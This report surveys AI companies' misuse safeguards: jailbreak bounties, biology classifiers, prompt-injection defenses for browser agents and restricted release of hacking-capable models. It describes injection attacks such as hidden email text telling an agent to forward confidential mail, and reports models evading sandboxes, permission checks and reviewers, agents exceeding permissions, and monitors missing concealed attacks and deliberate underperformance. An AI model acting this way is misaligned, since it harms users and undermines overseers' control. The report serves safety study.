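| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
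| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty program |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The production system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts is too few to be sure it is the safest. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The data can't distinguish the production system from the two in the middle rows.

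The zero results also depend on who did the testing. Expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026, it knew of none that had become public, although more than 100 hackers a month were working on its bounty program, which by then paid up to $45,000 per universal jailbreak. But the jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Anthropic had also put less effort into the slower monitoring of past conversations, one of the original ASL-3 measures, because it could rarely act on the results.

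Anthropic itself decides what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, the company replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 goes along with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Preventing misuse of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, may therefore depend more on its classifiers.

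### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is the best outside check on these claims. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gives the times as 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one.

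Other figures from the talk suggest that the companies' safeguards caused the improvement. Jailbreaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. If models had become harder to fool in general, the other content should have become harder to get too. A model's general ability also explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so companies can't count on more capable models to be more resistant.

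Seven hours of expert time is a small obstacle for a group that can hire an expert. It matters more for beginners, who depend on someone else publishing a jailbreak and are less likely to succeed if few people can find one and the company fixes it quickly. This argument assumes that a beginner needs a model's help for weeks or months. Anthropic considers that likely but acknowledges that someone might get a full plan in one session and then carry it out alone.

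In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi (2026) doubts the assumption because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. Zvi also notes that UK AISI appears to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including the bounty program. If so, a month with few bounty reports is weak evidence that the classifiers are resisting jailbreaks.

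### Eleven months without the filter

The biggest known failure happened on the platforms where workers from outside vendors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August disclosure that the blocking classifiers did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. A setting meant for internal use, rather than a jailbreak, had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have gotten a job with one of the vendors.

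Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message these people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read the 62 found no clear misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Even so, it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

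In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers. Zvi concludes that someone who claims to have defeated the classifiers may well have avoided them instead.

The episode also shows how easily a company could drop this protection. Anthropic did so by accident, on a large scale, and took eleven months to notice. The public knows only because the company chose to report it. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that doesn't show that theirs work better.

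### Whether the answers would help a beginner

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). A beginner with o3 might still be unable to do a virologist's work, since much of it depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a laboratory experiment that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little or no lab experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

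The models made no measurable difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent of the group with models (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (five people). Each group had about 77 people.

The result is hard to interpret because the numbers are so small. With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed about 13 or 14 for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial could therefore have missed a doubling of a beginner's chances of success.

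There were also signs that the models helped a little. The group that had them did better at 16 of 17 steps, and the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Someone who does well at one step is likely to do well at the next, so the 16 results are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be. Models from mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help in the lab, but far too little to make them virologists.

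Models seem to help more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, despite the models' safeguards. This fits Anthropic's planning trial, where people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans but still made critical errors.

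Another small trial by Anthropic tested whether a jailbreak restores the help that safeguards block. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience tried to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

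This trial provides the most direct evidence that the safeguards reduce a beginner's ability to plan an attack, because the participants had already gotten past the blocking. But it covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the answers as much. In the February 2025 challenge, the winning answers contained about 70 percent as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's answers. The attackers had no reason to improve an answer once it passed, so they could probably have gotten more details.

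All these trials used models that are now more than a year old. In February 2026, Anthropic was still citing the planning trial for Opus 4, because it reserves such expensive studies for weaker models that might not need the stronger protections. This is a sensible way to decide which models to protect, but it doesn't measure how much protecting the most capable ones helps. Zvi thinks Anthropic's later evidence on Claude Mythos 5 shows substantial uplift, which the company played down in its conclusions while also imposing very broad filters.

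Even large uplift in a lab would not translate directly into more attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is opinion rather than measurement, but a doubling would still be alarming given the harm a pandemic does.

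Some people think these trials study the wrong group. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site trial, argues that models will help experts before they help beginners, and that an expert with a model is more dangerous. If that is right, the trial's null result and the classifiers' success are both less reassuring, because experts know which questions look innocent and can tell when an answer is wrong.

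### When the attacker can choose another model

If a rival's model is nearly as good and has weaker safeguards, an attacker blocked by a classifier may just use that model instead. Companies that run classifiers would then annoy the biologists among their users for very little benefit.

Many other models have weaker safeguards. According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies across companies, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the effectiveness of safeguards as uneven and often uncertain.

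Anthropic estimates how much biological risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and what the total risk would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Neither estimate gives the risk in the actual market, where some developers have capable models and much weaker protection.

The main reply is that the strongest models matter most. A beginner who relies on a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete a ten-step project 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, that rises to 35 percent. A model that seems only slightly better can therefore be much more dangerous, so it is worth keeping from attackers even if the second-best model is free.

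How much a classifier reduces risk depends on how much the best unguarded model can help an attacker. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success alone, 2 percent with an open-weight model and 3 percent with the best guarded model when its classifier is off, a perfect classifier lowers the risk from 3 percent to 2. Without the open-weight model, it would lower the risk to 1 percent, so the open-weight model halves the classifier's benefit in this example.

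Classifiers can also help by delaying attackers. If open-weight models trail the best models protected by classifiers by six months, attackers who can't get past the classifiers are limited to what the best models could do six months earlier. Governments and vaccine makers can use that time to prepare, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can improve their checks on customers. But the delay is useful only if someone acts during it, and the benefit shrinks if open-weight models catch up or if one of them becomes good enough for what the attacker wants.

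It is hard to tell how many attackers look for the weakest model. WDBO (2026) describes one of the biological cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), a request for help making a virus more harmful. The report's cases can involve only people who chose Claude. People who went straight to an open-weight model and ran it on their own computers would not appear in any company's records.

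The objection would be much weaker if developers could build lasting protection into open-weight models. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on one method, which is to train models that work with proteins without the dangerous data. This reduced the models' dangerous abilities without much damage to their other abilities, but someone who downloads such a model may be able to restore the dangerous ones with further training.

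## Safeguards on products that let AI act for users

Agents are models that take actions over many steps, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. The biological classifiers protect the public from a small number of users, but safeguards on agents mostly need to protect users from strangers, who can make an agent act against the person using it. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it, while an agent acts by itself, often while logged in to the user's accounts.

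The usual attack is prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page, file or message to make an agent follow a stranger's instructions. In a typical case described by Anthropic, a user asks an agent to read their recent email and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message, apparently from a vendor, contains white text that the user can't see, with instructions to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent obeys, the user still gets the drafts and may never notice the theft.

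This works because a language model receives the user's request and the email's contents as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts are instructions. An ordinary mail program doesn't have this weakness because it only displays the message.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, the company tried it on 100 typical tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes, five of them serious or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

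### From reading a page to acting on it

The first defense against an injected instruction is the model's training. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all users of its Atlas browser a version of the browser's agent trained on attacks that another model had invented. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the method. The attacking model writes an injection, tries it on a simulated agent, receives a full record of how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the real agent to ignore the attacks that worked. In one of these attacks, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

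Training doesn't improve all of an agent's defenses at once. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95 percent of OpenAI's test cases for its visual browser, up from 89 percent for the latest version of Operator. But it resisted only 67 percent of attacks that told it to fetch private data, down from 75 percent.

Anthropic's browser agent, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome, has used classifiers called probes since November 2025 to scan each page or email Claude opens. When a probe detects a likely attack, the system warns Claude to be suspicious and, if necessary, to check with the user. A false alarm therefore does less harm than in the biological system, where it can stop the answer.

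Companies also put some sites and tasks off limits. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the August 2025 pilot blocked sites for financial services, adult content and pirated material. Such blocks are crude, but they work even if the model falls for an attack. In OpenAI's test, Operator refused 94 percent of high-risk tasks such as bank transactions.

An agent may have to ask for confirmation before it takes a consequential step. Operator was trained to stop before completing a purchase or sending an email, and in a test of 607 tasks it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the agent's own mistakes by about 90 percent. They are less dependable against attackers, because the model decides when to ask. Before Anthropic added new defenses to Claude for Chrome, Claude deleted a user's messages without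 asking after a malicious email about "mailbox hygiene" said that no further confirmation was required.

Supervised modes take that decision away from the model on sensitive pages. Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on email sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent applied it to email and bank accounts in July 2025, and Atlas launched with it that October, as Fortune (2025) reports.

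A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach. At launch, code run by ChatGPT agent could use the internet only to download images and certain datasets, which made it hard to send stolen files anywhere. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory in this product so that a prompt injection couldn't extract stored information about the user. Atlas has a logged-out mode that keeps the agent away from the user's accounts, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained a sandbox for files and network access in October 2025. During outside testing in 2026, however, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

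Finally, a monitor can stop the task. Operator's monitor checked the screen and paused the agent if it found a suspected injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34 percent. If every screen carried the same risk, a task with 100 screens would have a 29 percent chance of at least one needless pause. In December 2025, Google announced a related check for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model reviews each proposed action without receiving the raw web page, so text hidden on the page can't easily influence it. By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring everything its GPT-6 Astra model did with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

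### Attack rates before and after safeguards

Companies have published unusually detailed figures on how often injections succeed. These are the main results for browser agents with and without safeguards:

| Date | Agent | Attacks in the test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions | 62% | 23% |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
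| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | A program that combines known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Summer 2026 | The same model, with the November 2025 safeguards | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude in Chrome with Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

The attacks differ between rows, so the figures don't form a single trend. The August 2025 figures are for a mode in which Claude acted without asking the user. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection.

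The two results for Opus 4.5 are the most revealing. In November 2025, its safeguards appeared to stop more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the stronger attacks in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the safeguards from that same month stopped about one in twenty. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but the most likely explanation is that the safeguards worked against techniques Anthropic already knew and did little against new ones. The zero for Opus 5 could likewise rise once testers have had time to study the model. Of the attacks on Claude Fable 5, 0.3 percent still succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic considers low-severity.

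Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a 1 percent success rate for attacks that hijack an agent was still a meaningful risk. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent for ten attempts, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If a million agents read it, about 10,000 would be hijacked.

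Real attempts on one target are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100. The model probably resists some kinds of attack almost every time, so repeating them gains the attacker little. The formula for independent attempts therefore overstates the danger from a persistent attacker, although a 63 percent success rate is still high.

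Attackers' success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, VentureBeat reports. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

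Later models resisted attacks much better. In Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 in July 2026, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That test drew on 1,810 attacks in coding, computer use and other tool use. The two companies' models may not have faced exactly the same attacks, so the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is less certain than each company's own improvement. In OpenAI's internal test of attacks hidden in outside content, the success rate fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent.

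Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste into the chat. An employee who pastes in a supplier's email would not benefit from the improved handling of web pages.

### Who can check these figures

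Outsiders can check injection defenses more easily than most safety measures, because anyone with an account can attack the finished product. Users published successful attacks on Atlas within days of its launch. In one, a web page could make the agent overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link. Outside researchers also told OpenAI about an email attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing.

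Rival companies have cooperated on this problem too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition to hijack agents. Researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta wrote the paper with researchers from the British and American government bodies that test AI models.

Much of the other evidence comes from tests that only the company can run. Tech Digest reported that when OpenAI announced its new protections for Atlas in December 2025, a spokesperson declined to say whether they had measurably reduced successful attacks. The company conceded that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'".

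A perfect score in an internal test can also mean that the attacker was too weak. OpenAI sent 16,600 malicious emails to "dots", its always-on agents, and none succeeded. If the emails had been independent trials, the true success rate could still have been as high as about one in 5,500. A model from the same family as the one OpenAI uses to train its agents wrote the emails, so the agents may have been well prepared for that style of attack. Human testers found some weaknesses in dots, but they generally needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

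### Fewer interruptions

Safeguards that interrupt people are the hardest to keep. Early users of Operator complained about its pace and about having to supervise it, and one quoted by Futurism found it "simply too slow". When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent six months later, it kept watch mode but wrote that it might revisit watch mode, the network limits and the ban on memory.

Over about a year, Anthropic moved its browser product from asking users for approval toward automatic approval. In the August 2025 pilot, which had 1,000 users, Claude asked before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data, unless the user had turned on an experimental autonomous mode. Anthropic opened the product to everyone on its Max plan in November. By the general release in summer 2026, Claude could act without approval for each step. A classifier now compares each planned action with the user's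 original request and blocks it if they don't match, using the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode. Users can switch automatic approval off, but Anthropic made it the default in the browser's side panel for Cowork, its agent for office work.

OpenAI made a similar change in its coding agent, Codex. A feature called Auto-review has a second model judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox.

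Having a classifier instead of a person approve an agent's actions doesn't necessarily make the agent less safe. People tend to stop reading approval requests when they get too many, a problem classifiers don't have. Anthropic's result of zero for Opus 5 was obtained with automatic approval running.

OpenAI's tests also suggest that better models need less supervision. The company put its models in simulated workplaces full of traps, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. For Astra, it reduced unauthorized transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 percent but did not reduce leaks of private data, which stayed at a little over 4 percent.

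An automatic reviewer works only if the agent accepts its decisions. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review's refusals 5 percent of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In real use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around faulty permission checks and very rare cases of it starting other agents with the checks turned off. Together these made up less than 0.01 percent of the responses the company monitored.

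Longer unattended runs create a different problem, because an agent can carry permission for one task over to the next. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that handle recurring work across email, text messages and the workplace chat service Slack. In one test, the company gave them a first task, several related ones and a final task, and often changed what they were allowed to do without telling them. They exceeded their permissions in 8.6 percent of cases with five tasks in between, and in 19.7 percent with ten. None of the violations was severe, but an agent that runs for weeks will go through far more than ten tasks.

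A company can easily reverse these product settings by changing a default or unblocking a category of sites in an ordinary update. Users would notice if the requests for approval stopped, but they'd be unlikely to notice a more lenient classifier.

### What customers will pay for

Prompt injection mostly harms the customer, who can lose money or have their email leaked. Companies therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to prevent it than to prevent misuse for biological weapons, whose victims would mostly not be customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises better resistance to injection alongside lower running costs. Two weeks later the company released Claude Haiku 5.5 with lower prices and faster performance, but Pogorelec (2026) emphasized its resistance to injection in the headline, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

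Askell and colleagues worried in 2019 that customers couldn't tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Shared tests such as Gray Swan's partly solve that problem for prompt injections and let companies compete on safety, which counts against the strong version of the race-to-the-bottom claim. This competition is weak evidence that companies would give up revenue for safety, since a business that sells agents needs these defenses anyway. Somewhat better evidence is that Anthropic restricted its browser agent to a limited pilot in the autumn of 2025 because it considered the defenses unfinished, even as OpenAI launched Atlas.

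The commercial incentive also favors some safeguards over others. Resisting prompt injections protects customers, and Opus 5.5 was at least as good at this as Opus 5 when tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. In the same round of tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

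## Restricted and delayed release of models with strong hacking ability

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models that were unusually good at hacking. Holding a model back loses a company sales, whereas resistance to prompt injection helps it sell its agents. Outsiders can also see when a model is held back.

Hacking skill is hard to restrict because defenders need the same skill as attackers. Both search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do things they shouldn't be able to do, and both write exploits, which are programs that use these flaws. Defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is worth fixing. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't patched. If defenders get a strong model a few months before everyone else, they can patch many of these flaws before attackers have the same tool.

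### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

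The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 open-source software flaws that the model had rated as serious, and 91 percent were real. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. More patches were on the way, since many of the reports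 were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The head start that a restricted release gives defenders achieves very little for flaws that are still unpatched when the model goes on sale.

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to the model. They were in over 15 countries, and many worked in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It said it still wasn't selling its own model to the public because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse.

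Later that month, Anthropic gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters on dangerous subjects. The restriction on this level of ability had therefore lasted 8 to 12 weeks. Either the filters were nearly ready on 2 June, or Anthropic settled for less precise ones than it had wanted. The second explanation seems more likely, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad, unrefined biology filter to avoid a delay.

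Anthropic offered versions with looser safeguards, called Mythos, only to vetted customers. Since 6 October its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers of access for security professionals, one of which, Specialized Access, includes the original Glasswing partners. By then, restricting access to Mythos mattered less than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scores 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Only the safeguards on Opus keep the public from using that skill, and outsiders might not notice if Anthropic loosened them, though they would notice if it opened Mythos to everyone.

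### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave about 20 partners preview access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time. The US government had approved each partner individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that the government had requested the limit.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz points out that the approved list went further than President Trump's executive order of 2 June, in which he only asked companies to let agencies check powerful models before launch. Sol's abilities in coding and biology had also raised concern.

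OpenAI objected to the arrangement publicly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that it wasn't sustainable, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up voluntarily. The arrangement also put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than a delay on its own would have, because its closest rival also faced restrictions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that June. Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline and later restored it for a set of US organizations.

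### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

In August, OpenAI told Axios that its next model might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework and that it was slowing the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks". Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

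A model reaches this threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when it has only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits. The score is weak evidence because the flaws were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited another that it remembered.

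The expert trials are more convincing. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it only to ensure safety and check the results. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. In a separate trial, it started with an ordinary account on a well-defended operating system and gained full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

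*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security lab Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest ones, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, though a company in a hurry could have used those failures to argue for a lower rating. The Critical rating obliged OpenAI to do more work before it could sell the model.

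### What the rating required

The safeguards for a Critical model apply during development too, so before release OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra hacking something on its own. The second danger had arisen recently, though not with Astra, when agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks as a result.

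OpenAI made these changes to its internal work:

- It isolated risky research more strictly, so that a break-in at one point couldn't easily spread to the internet or to other internal systems.
- It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a company saves during training, and tightened access to them. A thief who copies an encrypted file still needs the key.
- It required new versions to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then restricted their use for an initial period.
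- It monitored everything the model did with tools. The monitor alerts a person, who can stop the work.

OpenAI paused any internal work that didn't meet these rules until it did.

OpenAI trained the public version of the model to resist jailbreaks better. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts in a set of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for Sol. Classifiers that run on the model's activations, similar to Anthropic's probes, can hold back an answer while a second check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI gives accounts that look risky a version of the model that refuses more often.

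The public version also has a monitor based on the internal one. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task that seems to go beyond what the user asked for. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step first, so some harm can happen before it reacts. When developers use a connection that doesn't link one request to the next, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

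Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and hide the attack, a monitor that could read only its written reasoning often missed the attack, while one that could also read its actions caught every attack. Concealed underperformance was much harder to detect: when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a software test without getting caught, the first layer of the production monitor flagged only 2.1 percent of the cases. Astra was following instructions in both tests, and in ordinary tests it respected limits better than Sol. But monitoring would be needed most if Astra stopped respecting limits, and OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model underperforming on purpose in that case.

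### Stopped work and access for defenders

OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, possibly including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue. For developers using OpenAI's API, the task ends. The company did not say how often this happens, so outsiders can't estimate how much legitimate work is disrupted.

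OpenAI intends the public version of Astra to refuse some security work. The model will review and patch code, but it completed only 2.4 percent of defensive tasks that required an exploit to prove a flaw was real, and 7.4 percent of red-teaming tasks, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission. Vetted defenders can apply for an access level called Daybreak Blue, which raises these figures to 92 and 76.9 percent.

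Daybreak Blue access is still limited. Even with it, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the arbitrary advanced hacking requests in a separate test. Members must also turn on stronger account security, because an attacker who stole an account would gain most of what the public version withholds.

At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that this kept some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. A large bank can pass vetting more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, though both may have flaws to find.

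### A British test with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026 the UK published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks had contained a deliberately planted way in. This one had none, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, and it had stronger security. The institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

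| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, but even that rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt. The institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

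The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test measures how well the models can hack, not how well OpenAI prevents people from using them to do so. The test was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test is a useful check on OpenAI's rating. Three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, the institute said its results supported that rating.

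Evidence about the safeguards comes from OpenAI and the firms it hired. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra before release and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a significant jailbreak, although they had more information about the defenses than an ordinary attacker would. OpenAI's own automated attacks found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then tried to block. One measured part of this effort used about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. That is small compared with several weeks of delayed sales.

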